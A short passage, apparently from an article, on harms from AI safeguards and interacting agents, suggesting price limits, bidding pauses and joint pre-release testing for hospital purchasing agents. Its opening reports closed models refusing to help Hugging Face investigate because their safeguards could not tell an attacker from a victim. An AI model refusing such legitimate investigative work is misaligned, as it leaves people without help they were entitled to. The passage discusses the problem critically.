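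Safeguards can cause harm that no one intends. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because their safeguards, built to stop attackers, couldn't distinguish an attacker from a victim.

The measures that help come from safety engineering. The hospitals could set a maximum price, and the marketplace could pause bidding when a price rises too fast, as stock exchanges do with trading. Developers could test agents together before release. The method Carlucci and colleagues used on AI companies could also reveal a loop that neither hospital would notice, because it starts with who controls what rather than with an adversary.

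Other industries have used such methods for decades, but people have much less experience with AI agents that belong to different companies. Although a price limit needs only one hospital's consent, a joint test requires both hospitals, and perhaps two rival developers, to share information about their agents before anything has gone wrong.
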